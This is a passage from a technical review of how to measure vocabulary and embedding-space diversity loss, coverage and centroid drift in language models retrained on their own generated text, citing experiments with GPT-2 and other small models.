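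Variety can also be measured at a third level, within a single text. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues, 2026) uses word entropy to measure variety within each sample and a phrase-based score to measure variety across the whole set. A model that wrote the same varied paragraph 1,000 times would score well on the first measure and very badly on the second.

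### GPT-2 trained on its own text at different temperatures

Srivastava's main experiment tests how the four entropies change in a real self-training loop. In each generation, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) continued 256 short openings from English books, then trained on the result for two passes. The weights carried over from one generation to the next. Srivastava varied the temperature of the training samples and their top-p, a setting that keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. Each of the 20 combinations was run with five seeds for nine generations.

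The sampler used for measurement stayed at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95 throughout. Srivastava also recorded each model's perplexity on a novel outside the training data. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so a higher value means worse prediction.

The table gives the changes from generation 0 to generation 9 when training samples were not truncated (top-p of 1). Entropies are in bits. Srivastava cut each pair of texts to the same length, between about 48,000 and 70,000 words.

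| Training temperature | Types | $H_0$ | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $H_\infty$ | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −95% | −4.35 | −3.39 | −1.50 | −0.59 | 11.6× |
| 0.90 | −87% | −2.91 | −2.26 | −0.89 | −0.23 | 7.8× |
| 1.00 | −43% | −0.81 | +0.08 | +0.94 | +0.93 | 3.8× |
| 1.10 | +85% | +0.88 | +3.14 | +4.87 | +4.16 | 8.1× |
| 1.25 | +172% | +1.44 | +4.36 | +6.62 | +6.66 | 45.0× |

Training on low-temperature samples lowered every entropy and training on high-temperature samples raised every entropy, but the measures switched from falling to rising at different temperatures. Using extra runs near temperature 1, Srivastava estimated the switch at 0.927 for min-entropy, 0.962 for collision entropy, 0.997 for Shannon entropy and 1.035 for richness. These values are interpolated between the temperatures tested, so the third decimal means little. Their ranking is more certain because it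 held in all 4,000 random resamplings of the five seeds. At four tested temperatures (0.95, 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02), richness fell while min-entropy rose.

The result at temperature 1 matters most, because untruncated sampling at that temperature leaves the model's distribution unaltered. When Srivastava compared only the first 13,000 words of each text, generation 9 had 24% fewer distinct words than generation 0 but 0.91 bits more collision entropy. Chance cannot explain the rise in entropy, because chance increases the expected probability that two words match, and a higher match probability means lower collision entropy. In GPT-2 that probability fell by nearly half, from 0.0078 to 0.0041.

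Most of the change came from a few very common words. The share of "the" fell from 4.9% to 1.8%. The ten most common words at generation 0, all function words such as "the", "to" and "and", accounted for slightly more than the whole fall in the match probability. After Srivastava removed the 50 most common words from both texts, all four entropies fell. Collision entropy therefore rose because GPT-2 used fewer function words, which may mean that its grammar was breaking down. The rise is not evidence that its subject matter became more varied.

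Standard diversity scores barely changed. At temperature 1, distinct-2 changed by 0.024, distinct-3 by 0.008 and self-BLEU by 0.019, and the signs of these changes differed between seeds. A researcher who used only these scores could have concluded that the outputs had not changed, although the vocabulary had shrunk by 43% and perplexity had nearly quadrupled.

Theory explains only part of the pattern. With unlimited samples and perfect training, temperature 1 would leave the distribution unchanged, entropies of every order above 0 would switch from contraction to expansion at that temperature, and richness would never change. Finite samples remove rare words, so richness plausibly needs a temperature above 1 to stay constant. In Srivastava's simulation of a simple word model with finite samples and a little smoothing, richness crossed last, at 1.129. But collision entropy and min-entropy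 both crossed at about 0.99, much closer to 1 than in GPT-2. Srivastava reports the order of the crossings in neural models as an observation without a full explanation.

### How text length reverses the result

The loss of types at temperature 1 appears only in long texts. In the first 1,000 words, generation 9 had more types than generation 0 in every seed. The table gives the average change in $H_0$ for different text lengths, and the number of seeds in which richness fell while min-entropy rose.

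| Words compared | Change in $H_0$ | Seeds with the split |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | +0.28 | 0 of 5 |
| 1,000 | +0.20 | 0 of 5 |
| 3,000 | −0.03 | 3 of 5 |
| 5,000 | −0.13 | 4 of 5 |
| 13,000 | −0.40 | 5 of 5 |
| 40,000 | −0.72 | 5 of 5 |

The number of types in a short sample depends mainly on how often the common words repeat. In $N$ independent draws, the expected number of types is $\sum_i [1-(1-p_i)^N]$, where $p_i$ is the probability of word $i$. For two draws this equals 2 minus the collision probability, so the expected number of types in a two-word sample determines the collision entropy, and vice versa. As the sample grows, rare words contribute more.

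The 100-word example behaves the same way. A sample of five words contains 3.5 distinct words on average when drawn from the earlier distribution and 3.8 when drawn from the later one. With a sample of 50, the earlier distribution gives more distinct words, 12.9 on average compared with 8.7.

A rise in the type-token ratio averaged over short windows means that words repeat less within a few sentences, but the total vocabulary may still be shrinking. In Srivastava's runs at temperature 1, the ratio in 100-word windows rose from 0.746 to 0.841 while the full texts lost 43% of their types. Ming Liu found a similar rise in a separate study of self-training and syntax.

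Collision entropy depends much less on length than richness does. Srivastava drew 13,000 words at random from GPT-2's word frequencies at generation 0. The sample understated collision entropy by about 0.013 bits. It understated richness by 1.69 bits because it contained only 31% of the types. Any claim about lost vocabulary should therefore state how many words the researcher compared.

### Replications and exceptions

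Srivastava repeated the untruncated experiment with five new seeds, after fixing the temperatures, text lengths and analysis in advance. The crossings came in the same order, at 0.906, 0.962, 0.999 and 1.032. At temperature 1, the number of types again fell and min-entropy rose in every new seed. The order also stayed the same with the measurement sampler's top-p changed to 0.9 or 1.

The crossings moved in other models. The table includes two of these models that Srivastava trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

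| Model | $H_\infty$ | $H_2$ | $H_1$ | $H_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, LoRA | 0.884 | 0.932 | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| OLMo-2-1B, LoRA | 0.940 | 1.000 | 1.011 | 1.020 |
| German GPT-2 | 0.984 | 1.004 | 1.030 | 1.055 |
| Hindi GPT-2 | 1.000 | 1.020 | 1.035 | 1.044 |

For GPT-2 with LoRA, all four crossings lie below 1, so fair sampling raised every entropy. The Hindi result is fragile because no tested temperature showed the split directly, and because removing a punctuation mark that the word splitter had left attached to words swapped the order of $H_\infty$ and $H_2$.

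The results also depend on the unit of analysis. Srivastava rescored the English and Hindi texts by characters, bytes and other units, which gave 13 distinct measurements. Min-entropy crossed before richness in 12 of them, but all four crossings kept their order in only nine. The order reversed for three-word phrases in English. At temperature 1, the min-entropy of these phrases fell by 0.83 bits because loops such as "haydn haydn haydn" made a few phrases very common, even though the same texts had become less concentrated in single words.

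Training on truncated samples (top-p of 0.8) normally lowers every entropy measure, but in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct it raised collision entropy by 0.47 bits and min-entropy by 1.62 bits, even though it removed 59% of the types. Srivastava traced this to a repetition penalty, a decoding setting that makes words less likely once they have appeared. The model's default configuration included a penalty of 1.1, which had applied to both training and measurement. Without it, the model lost 86% of its types, and collision entropy fell by 1.18 bits instead of rising.

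### What the sign of a change can diagnose

Srivastava tested whether a developer who monitors one chain can tell what is happening to the model from the direction of an entropy change. The test covered ten settings that differed in language, model and training method. Each setting had three chains trained on truncated samples and three trained on untruncated ones. An entropy measure passed if it moved one way in all the truncated chains and the other way in all the untruncated ones.

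Richness passed in two of the ten settings, collision entropy in three and min-entropy in seven. No order passed in more than seven, although order 10 would pass in eight if the rerun without the repetition penalty replaced the original. Many failures occurred because the untruncated chains barely moved. Over nine generations, for example, collision entropy changed by 0.02 bits in German and 0.08 in Spanish.

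Comparing entropy levels across chains worked much better. In every setting and at every order tested, all three truncated chains ended with lower entropy than all three untruncated ones. Entropy is therefore good at ranking chains that start from the same model, but a developer with only one chain has nothing to rank it against.

The direction of an entropy change does not show whether the model got worse. At a training temperature of 0.70 every entropy fell, at 1.25 every entropy rose, and perplexity increased greatly in both cases. Entropy can also move back toward its starting value, which looks like a partial recovery, while the model gets worse. With top-p at 0.6, raising the training temperature from 1.00 to 1.18 reduced the loss of collision entropy from 1.49 to 1.26 bits, but perplexity rose from 11.6 to 37.3 times its original value.

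Training on human text is the most informative control because it can produce the same split between richness and min-entropy while the model improves. Srivastava fine-tuned GPT-2 on real books in three runs. Richness fell by 0.64 bits on average and min-entropy rose by 0.43, while perplexity on the unseen novel fell to 0.60 times its starting value. A plausible reason is that the model was adapting to the narrower vocabulary of a few books.

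In a matched comparison, five chains then trained on their own text, five trained on human text for the same number of updates, and five models were left untrained. An alarm was set to fire when richness and min-entropy moved in opposite directions by more than 0.2 bits each, or when either moved by more than one bit. It fired on all ten trained chains and on none of the untrained models. The alarm therefore detected that training had changed the word distribution, but not whether the training was harmful or useful.

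### How to read a fall, a rise or a split

If every order falls, and the text length, measurement sampler and unit have stayed fixed, the model is using fewer words and relying more on the most common ones. This is good evidence that its vocabulary has contracted, but it does not identify the cause. Liu and Han trained two chains from StableLM-2-1.6B that differed only in how they set the random seed. Over three generations, distinct-4 fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in the chain that reused the same seed, but only to 0.95 in the chain that changed it each generation. Most of the narrowing in the first chain came from the sampler's repeated random draws, which training then reinforced.

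A rise at high orders means that the most common words have lost some of their share, but it does not show that the outputs cover a wider range. Even richness can rise during contraction, because an increase in the number of types shows only that the model gained more words than it lost. A model that lost 1,000 of the base model's words and gained 1,500 new ones would have a larger vocabulary but would cover less of the original one. Detecting that loss requires comparing the model's outputs with the base model's, by word or by embedding.

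When richness falls and the higher orders rise, the model has lost rare words and is using its common words more evenly. This is evidence that the tail of the vocabulary contracted at the text length compared, but not that the whole distribution narrowed or widened.

These results don't show where the outputs are, because replacing each distinct word with its own new word would leave every entropy unchanged, as with the story openings that only moved. Meshchaninov and colleagues give an example from models that were not trained on their own output. One model's texts had an average word entropy of 4.26, almost the same as the 4.27 of real text, but scored 0.8 out of 100 on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated texts match real ones.

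Distinct-$n$ and the type-token ratio have the same limitation. When Liu and Han trained Granite-3.3-2B on its own text with independent seeds, distinct-4 stayed near 1 for three generations, even though 93% of the samples contained long runs of symbols by then. Perplexity and the movement of the embedding centroid both showed the change.

Entropy can also look normal after the outputs have left the region the researcher is measuring. Srivastava trained a Chinese GPT-2 on its own samples at temperature 1.5. Chinese characters fell from 84% of its output to 5% within two generations, and fragments of Latin script replaced them. By generation 9, each set of samples contained an average of only 145 Chinese characters, but their collision entropy was still 4.78 bits.

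## Spread and support coverage in embedding space

Word counts can stay high even when every output is about the same subject, as with the hundred differently worded storm openings. Embedding-based measures can detect this narrowing. Some describe only the spread of the outputs, while others estimate support coverage, the share of the base model's range that a later model still produces.

### Distance, variance, rank and the Vendi score

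Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the embeddings of $n$ outputs, with centroid $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The simplest measure of spread is the mean pairwise distance:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert.$$

Squaring each distance before averaging gives twice the total variance $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma=\sum_i\lambda_i$, where the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\Sigma$ are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. The mean distance and the total variance therefore measure much the same thing, although squaring gives distant outputs more weight.

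Neither measure shows how many directions the outputs vary in. The effective rank does:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

It depends only on the proportions between the variances, so it doesn't change if the whole cloud of outputs shrinks evenly. The log-determinant, $\sum_i\log\lambda_i$, responds to both kinds of loss. For a Gaussian, entropy is half the log-determinant plus a constant. The table compares the three measures for embeddings with two coordinates.

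| Variances along the two directions | Total variance | Effective rank | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | −9.2 |
| 1.99 and 0.01 | 2 | 1.03 | −3.9 |

In the last row the outputs have almost collapsed onto a line, but the total variance has not changed.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that needs only a similarity function, which gives 1 for two identical outputs. The similarities between all pairs form an $n\times n$ matrix $K$. The eigenvalues $\nu_i$ of $K/n$ add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities, and the score is

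$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\nu_i\log\nu_i\Big).$$

The Vendi score is an effective number of distinct outputs. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the score for $n$ outputs ranges from 1, when all are identical, to $n$, when they are completely dissimilar, and the time to compute it generally grows with the cube of $n$. If any two of the story openings described earlier have a similarity of 1 when they are the same kind and 0 otherwise, the score is 3.6 for the base model, 1.5 for the model that only narrowed, and 3.6 for the model that only moved.

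*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders, which correspond to the Rényi entropies. At order 2, the score is 1 divided by the average squared similarity of two randomly drawn outputs. If similarity is always 0 or 1, that average is the probability that the two outputs match. A score of one order can show narrowing when a score of another order does not, as also happens with words.

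### What a common shift does to these measures

Mean pairwise distance, total variance and effective rank measure contraction but not displacement, because they do not change when every output moves by the same vector $v$. The difference between any two outputs stays the same, since $(z_i+v)-(z_j+v)=z_i-z_j$, and the centroid also moves by $v$, so $\Sigma$ does not change. The Vendi score is also unaffected if similarity depends only on distance, as in $\exp(-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/2h^2)$, where $h$ sets how quickly similarity fades.

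Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, so it can change when both vectors shift by the same amount. Two outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0 and a Vendi score of 2. If both shift by $(3,3)$, the distance between them stays the same, but their cosine similarity rises to 0.96 and their Vendi score falls to 1.10. A researcher could mistake this shift for a loss of nearly half the diversity.

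Scaling every embedding to unit length causes the same problem for distances. In the example, the distance between the two outputs after scaling is 1.41 before the shift and 0.28 after it. For unit vectors the average squared length is 1, so

$$\operatorname{tr}\Sigma = 1-\lVert\mu\rVert^2.$$

Many sentence encoders scale their embeddings to unit length by default. The length of the centroid then determines the total variance, so anything that lengthens the centroid looks like contraction. Rotating the whole set of embeddings leaves the spread unchanged because it preserves every distance and angle. If the unscaled embeddings are available, computing the spread from both versions shows whether the scaling produced the change.

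### Variety that comes from the prompts

Total variance also depends on the prompts. If $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the centroid and covariance of the outputs for prompt $c$, and each prompt has the same number of outputs, then

$$\operatorname{tr}\Sigma=\overline{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_c}+\overline{\lVert\mu_c-\mu\rVert^2},$$

where the bars average over prompts. As with next-token and whole-text entropy, the total can stay high even when there is no variety within any one prompt.

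Wu and Farnia (2026) use a conditional Vendi score in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* to exclude the diversity that comes from the prompts. They compute the entropy of prompt–output pairs, subtract the entropy of the prompts, and take the exponential. This works even with a single output per prompt. They compared short continuations by three families of open models with the real continuations in the models' training data. Even when they sampled from the models' unaltered probabilities, the score was 12% lower than in the training data for OLMo and 8% lower for Pythia and GPT-Neo. A base model may therefore be narrower than human text before self-training begins, and comparisons with generation 0 leave out this loss.

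Outputs pooled from several models raise a similar issue, because the models can converge without any one of them narrowing. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) had three models, which were not retrained, write one-sentence forecasts about Bitcoin for 60 rounds while reading from a shared pool of posts. The overall distance between the models' average embeddings fell from more than 20 to about 5, which shows that the models converged. Wang and colleagues also plotted the individual responses, and the spread of each model's responses shrank almost to a point, which shows that each model narrowed too.

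### Sigma: estimating contraction from part of the output

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, use the log-determinant to track contraction when there are too many outputs to analyse. They work with the Gram matrix, $G=\sum_j z_jz_j^\top$, which has one row and one column for each of the $m$ coordinates of an embedding. If a researcher embeds only $n_A$ of the outputs and gets the Gram matrix $G_A$, then

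$$\det G_A\;\le\;\det G\;\le\;\prod_{i=1}^m\big(\lambda_i(G_A)+\beta\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix of the unseen outputs. Since $\beta$ is unknown, Gu and colleagues replace it with the largest value it could have, which often makes the upper bound very loose. Their second method assumes that the embedded outputs are a fair sample. In that case $\log\det G_A-m\log n_A$ approaches a fixed value as the sample grows, so a sustained fall indicates a change in the outputs.

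They tested both methods on OPT-125M, a small language model, over 50 generations. Each generation trained only on the previous one's continuations of 1,000 passages of software documentation. The evaluation prompts, measurement sampler and 384-coordinate encoder stayed fixed. The second measure fell by 151 when every generation restarted from the base weights and by 1,537 when the weights carried over. Across the 384 directions, the typical eigenvalue (the geometric mean) therefore shrank by about a third in the first case and by 98% in the second.

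The measure changed unevenly in both runs. With restarts, it had fallen by 139 at generation 5 and then fluctuated between 108 and 181 below its starting value, so most of the narrowing happened early. With carried-over weights, it was 1,323 below the start at generation 34, 305 below at generation 35 and 1,285 below at generation 36, so a reading from a single generation could be badly misleading.

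The upper bound was less useful. In Gu and colleagues' own values, it jumped from 2 below its starting value at generation 18 to 1,921 above it at generation 19, then stayed in the hundreds or higher for most of the next 25 generations. Yet they describe it as staying near zero when the weights carried over, and they treat a gap between the two measures as a sign of early collapse. A measure of contraction should not rise like this while the outputs narrow. The cause may be a change in the number of unseen outputs, which sets the scale of the bound.

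Sigma also does not subtract the centroid, so a common shift can change its value. Without the small constant that Gu and colleagues add for numerical stability, the exact relation is

$$\log\det(\Sigma+\mu\mu^\top)=\log\det\Sigma+\log(1+\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu).$$

The last term lies between 0 and about 14 when the constant is 0.001, the embeddings have length at most 1, and the sample contains 1,000 outputs. The missing subtraction could therefore explain only a small part of the fall of 151.

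### Nearest-neighbour precision and recall

Support coverage estimates the region of embedding space that each model's outputs occupy, to check whether the later model still writes what the base model wrote. A measure of spread cannot show this. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues developed the standard method for images in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019). They draw a ball around each item, just large enough to reach the item's $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set, and the balls together approximate the region.

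Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the base model's outputs, with balls $B(x_i)$, and $y_1,\dots,y_M$ the later model's outputs, with balls $B(y_j)$. Precision is the share of later outputs that fall inside the base model's region, and recall is the share of base outputs that fall inside the later model's region:

$$\text{precision}=\frac1M\,\#\Big\{j: y_j\in\bigcup_i B(x_i)\Big\},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac1N\,\#\Big\{i: x_i\in\bigcup_j B(y_j)\Big\}.$$

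Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two alternatives that use only the balls around the base outputs. Coverage is the share of those balls that contain at least one later output. Density is the average number of those balls that contain a given later output, divided by $k$:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1N\,\#\big\{i:\text{some } y_j\in B(x_i)\big\},\qquad \text{density}=\frac1{kM}\sum_{j=1}^M\#\big\{i: y_j\in B(x_i)\big\}.$$

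Suppose the embeddings have a single coordinate and the base model's outputs form two clusters, one at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other at 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24. With $k=1$, every base ball has a radius of 1. The table counts each distinct output once and shows what happens when the later model changes in different ways.

| Change | Later outputs | Total variance | Recall | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
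| None | 0–4, 20–24 | 102 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One cluster lost | 0–4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both clusters thinned | 0, 2, 4, 20, 22, 24 | 103 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both clusters moved | 10–14, 30–34 | 102 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One lost, the other moved | 10–14 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recall falls both when a cluster disappears and when the clusters move, so low recall alone does not show that the outputs have narrowed. Precision stays at 1 when a cluster disappears, because the base model could have written everything the trained model still writes, but it falls to 0 when the clusters move. If precision and recall are both low, the outputs may have narrowed as well as moved. The last two rows differ only in total variance, so a researcher also needs to measure spread.

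Thinning leaves recall at 1 because the later model's balls grow to fill the gaps. This growth can also make recall far too high. If the later model produced only two outputs, at 0 and 24, their balls would each have a radius of 24 and contain every base output. Recall and precision would both be 1, but coverage would be 0.4 because only four of the ten base balls contain 0 or 24. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) uses two distant points in this way to construct a useless model with near-perfect scores, and *Rarity Score* (2022) notes that isolated outputs can also inflate recall.

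Coverage can also miss changes in spread. In a test from *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (Park and Kim, 2023), coverage stayed at 1 while the spread of the generated distribution varied from 0.2 to 1. Density is even less reliable. It should be close to 1 when two distributions are identical, but Park and Kim found a large bias with 10,000 samples or fewer, and Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2024) found it unreliable as the number of samples grew, in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*.

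### Regions that are missed and regions that are under-filled

Recall and coverage do not register how often the later model visits a region, so a model can almost abandon part of its range without lowering either score. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, point out that changing the temperature never changes a model's support, because every token keeps some probability. They therefore use a version of recall that compares probabilities. If $p$ is the base distribution and $q$ the later one, it is

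$$\beta_\lambda=\sum_i\min\big(p_i,\;q_i/\lambda\big).$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, a kind of output counts in full if the later model gives it at least a tenth of its original probability. Suppose the story model's four kinds of opening go from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to 85%, 13%, 1% and 1%. All four kinds still occur, so recall based on support is 1, but $\beta_{0.1}$ is 0.90 and $\beta_1$ is 0.55. Verine and colleagues also show that raising the temperature often lowers this kind of recall even as it raises entropy, because probability goes to tokens that make no sense in context.

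*CADMA* (2026) measures the same kind of loss with samples. It pairs base outputs with later outputs that lie inside their balls, using each output at most once and making as many pairs as possible. With equal sample sizes, this divides the base outputs into three shares: those with no later output in their balls, which the model has missed; those with a later output in range but no partner, which lie in under-filled regions; and those with a partner. Ordinary coverage counts the last two shares together. Later outputs that fall inside a ball but have no partner indicate over-filled regions.

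In the two-cluster example, suppose the later model writes eight outputs in the first cluster, with at least one at each of the five original positions, and two in the second cluster, at 21 and 23. Precision, recall and coverage are all 1. But only two of the five base outputs in the second cluster can be paired with later outputs, so the paired share is 0.7 and the under-filled share is 0.3. The three surplus outputs in the first cluster give an over-filled share of 0.3.

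The method also limits the size of unusually large balls, which reduces the influence of outliers. In four tests with known answers, two on artificial data and two on photographs, the paired share had an average error of 0.027, compared with 0.209 for coverage and 0.213 for recall. A simpler measure, ClippedCoverage, had an average error of 0.035, but it does not distinguish missed regions from under-filled ones. *CADMA* does not test the method on text. It uses large neighbourhoods, with $k=70$, because small ones gave low scores even when the two sets matched. That setting would be hard to use with a few hundred texts.

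### Coverage compared with a second sample

Two finite samples from the same source do not cover each other completely, so coverage needs a baseline. Yang, Wenger and So (2026) provide one in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, which studies how much of the range of human writing is reached by language models. They split the human texts into two equal sets and measured how much of the first set the second one covered. Then they replaced the second set with the same number of model outputs. Every ball had the same radius, the median distance from a human text to its 15th nearest neighbour.

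The table shows results averaged over five models, each sampled at temperatures of 0.3 and 1. "In range" is the share of texts within the human region, which corresponds to precision.

| Task | Coverage, models | Coverage, people | In range, models | In range, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Ten unrelated nouns | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

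The models mostly wrote things that people also write, but they covered only about half as much of the human range. A lost cluster produces this same pattern of high precision and low coverage. The study did not involve self-training, but its design would apply directly to self-trained models. A researcher could draw two samples from the base model, measure how well one covers the other, and divide the later model's coverage by that figure.

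Yang and colleagues also tested whether mean pairwise distance could substitute for coverage. Across the ten combinations of model and temperature, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.35 to 0.89, depending on the task and the encoder. The measures can differ because outputs can be far apart without covering the region the reference texts occupy.

### Neighbourhood size, encoder and rare outputs

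Neighbourhood size strongly affects the result. For the rope task, the models' average coverage relative to people was 0.29 when Yang and colleagues used the 5th nearest neighbour to set the radius and 0.51 when they used the 30th. With the 15th neighbour, it rose from 0.21 to 0.76 as they raised the radius from the 25th to the 90th percentile of the distances. The models stayed below the human baseline at every setting, so the direction of the difference is much better established than its size. Comparisons between generations need the same $k$ and the same rule for the radius.

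Changing the encoder affected the results less. Across three encoders, relative coverage ranged from 0.42 to 0.50 for the ten nouns and from 0.53 to 0.59 for fan fiction. But agreement between encoders does not show that they capture every kind of variety. Yang and colleagues had two people and two language models judge whether fan fiction passages that counted as covered resembled the nearest model output. The judges found clear similarity in theme in 52% of cases, in style in 43%, and in events in only 32%. If self-training reduced a model's range of plots but not its range of themes, these embeddings might show little change.

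If a small reference sample contains no examples of a rare kind of output, recall cannot fall when the model stops producing that kind. Even with a large sample, losing a kind that makes up one in 1,000 outputs would lower recall by only about 0.001.

Rare outputs matter because losses tend to be concentrated among them. Yang and colleagues found that models fell furthest behind people in the outer parts of the human distribution, and that small samples understated the gap. With 200 fan fiction passages, the model with the highest coverage reached 0.61 of the human baseline on the outermost 30% of human passages. With 2,000 passages, this fell to 0.41, because the additional human texts covered many more of the unusual passages than the additional model outputs did.

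## Centroid displacement

Centroid displacement is the distance between the average embedding of a later generation's outputs and the average embedding of generation 0's. Precision and recall can show that the later outputs have left the base model's region, but not how far they have moved, because both measures are zero once the two regions stop overlapping. The average can also move when a model stops producing some of its old outputs, so displacement alone doesn't show that the model is producing anything new.

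### Computing the distance

A researcher gives each generation the same prompts, draws outputs with the same measurement sampler and embeds them with the same encoder. The next step is to average twice, over the outputs for each prompt and then over the prompts. If there are $C$ prompts and prompt $c$ has $n_c$ outputs in generation $t$, then

$$\mu_{t,c}=\frac1{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c} z_{t,c,j},\qquad \mu_t=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mu_{t,c},$$

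and the displacement is $\lVert\mu_t-\mu_0\rVert$.

Averaging within each prompt first, then across prompts, gives every prompt the same weight, so the centroid doesn't shift merely because some prompts have more usable answers than others. Suppose half the prompts ask for recipes and half for poems, and a later model leaves half of its answers to each poem prompt blank. If the researcher discards the blanks and averages all the remaining answers together, the centroid moves toward the recipes by a sixth of the distance between the two kinds of text, even though the recipes and the surviving poems are the same as before.

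Changes for different prompts can also cancel. If the recipes become more formal and the poems become less formal by the same amount, the overall centroid does not move. The average of the per-prompt distances $\lVert\mu_{t,c}-\mu_{0,c}\rVert$ would show the change, and it is never smaller than the overall displacement. However, it has a higher noise floor (the distance between the centroids of two samples from the same model) because each prompt's centroid comes from fewer outputs.

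### Dividing by a spread or a reference distance

A displacement of 0.05 means little on its own, because some encoders place all texts much closer together than others do. Dividing by the starting spread gives a number that can be compared across encoders:

$$\frac{\lVert\mu_t-\mu_0\rVert}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0}}.$$

Centroid displacement should be divided by the spread of generation 0, since dividing by the current spread mixes contraction into the result. If the centroid moves by 0.1 while the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the displacement is 0.2 starting standard deviations but one current standard deviation. Using the spread within prompts also helps, because variety between prompts adds to the total variance and makes a change in the answers look smaller.

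The total spread adds up the variance of every coordinate, so a large movement in one direction can look small when measured against it. With 400 coordinates of equal variance, a displacement of 0.2 total standard deviations is four standard deviations along the direction of movement, far enough that two bell curves would hardly overlap. It therefore helps to report the displacement relative to the spread in that direction as well.

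The other option is to compare the displacement with a distance readers already understand. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) does this for three collections of web pages used to train language models: DCLM-Baseline, Nemotron-CC and FineWeb-Edu. It embeds documents from each year and measures how far the yearly centroid has moved since 2013. The largest movement within one collection was about as large as the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013, and about half the distance between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. For a self-trained model, a natural reference is the distance between the base model's centroid and that of human answers to the same prompts.

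### What cosine distance leaves out

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two centroids, so it ignores their lengths. For unit-length embeddings with centroid $\mu$, the total variance is $1-\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, so the centroid gets longer as the outputs narrow. If the outputs narrow evenly around one direction and the total variance falls from 0.64 to 0.36, the centroid's length rises from 0.6 to 0.8 but its direction stays the same. The cosine distance is then 0, while the Euclidean distance is 0.2, a quarter of the starting standard deviation, even though the outputs have only narrowed.

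But adding the same vector to every embedding also changes the cosines, as with the Vendi score, so real movements almost disappear if all embeddings share a large component. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) compared one language model's internal vectors under different prompts. After padding was added to the prompt, the average cosine similarity with the original vectors was 0.96, or 0.85 if the mean of each set was subtracted first. For a much larger change, the two values were 0.50 and 0.16.

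A researcher can reduce the problem by subtracting a fixed reference mean, such as the centroid of a general text collection. The generation-0 centroid cannot serve as the reference, because subtracting it from itself leaves a vector with no direction. (The cosine between successive movements of the centroid is a different quantity, which measures whether a chain keeps going the same way.)

### How losing a cluster moves the centroid

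Suppose 90% of the base model's outputs lie at one point and 10% at another, a distance $D$ away. The centroid is $0.1D$ from the large cluster. The variance is $0.9\times0.1\times D^2=0.09D^2$, so the standard deviation is $0.3D$. If a later model stops producing the small cluster, the centroid moves by $0.1D$, a third of the starting standard deviation, even though the base model could have produced every remaining output.

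Over ten generations with 100 samples each, chance alone would typically move the centroid by about a third of a standard deviation, which is easy to mistake for real movement.

If the small cluster's share is $\epsilon$, losing it moves the centroid by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}$$

starting standard deviations. This gives 0.1 for a cluster that makes up 1% of the outputs and 1 for a cluster that makes up half. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the same expression is an upper limit for any arrangement of outputs, provided that the remaining outputs keep their original proportions and that the standard deviation is the one along the direction of movement. Moving the centroid by two standard deviations through losses alone would therefore mean losing at least 80% of the outputs.

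Several checks help distinguish a lost cluster from real movement. One is to project the base outputs onto the line through the two centroids and see whether the new centroid falls within their range. If it lies beyond all of them, no reweighting of those outputs could produce it, so the later model must be writing something the base sample did not contain. A centroid within the range does not rule out new content, because entirely new outputs can also average to a point there. Checking whether the new centroid is some weighted average of the old outputs would test the whole cloud instead of one line, but when there are fewer outputs than coordinates, nearly every new centroid fails this test, even one computed from a second sample of the base model.

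Nearest-neighbour precision is another check. In the example, it stays at 1 while recall falls to 0.9. As with coverage, a second base sample provides the baseline.

The most informative check is whether reweighting the old outputs reproduces the shift. Divide the base outputs into clusters and assign each later output to the nearest one. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be cluster $k$'s share of the base and later outputs, and let $m_{0,k}$ and $m_{t,k}$ be its centroids in the two generations. Then

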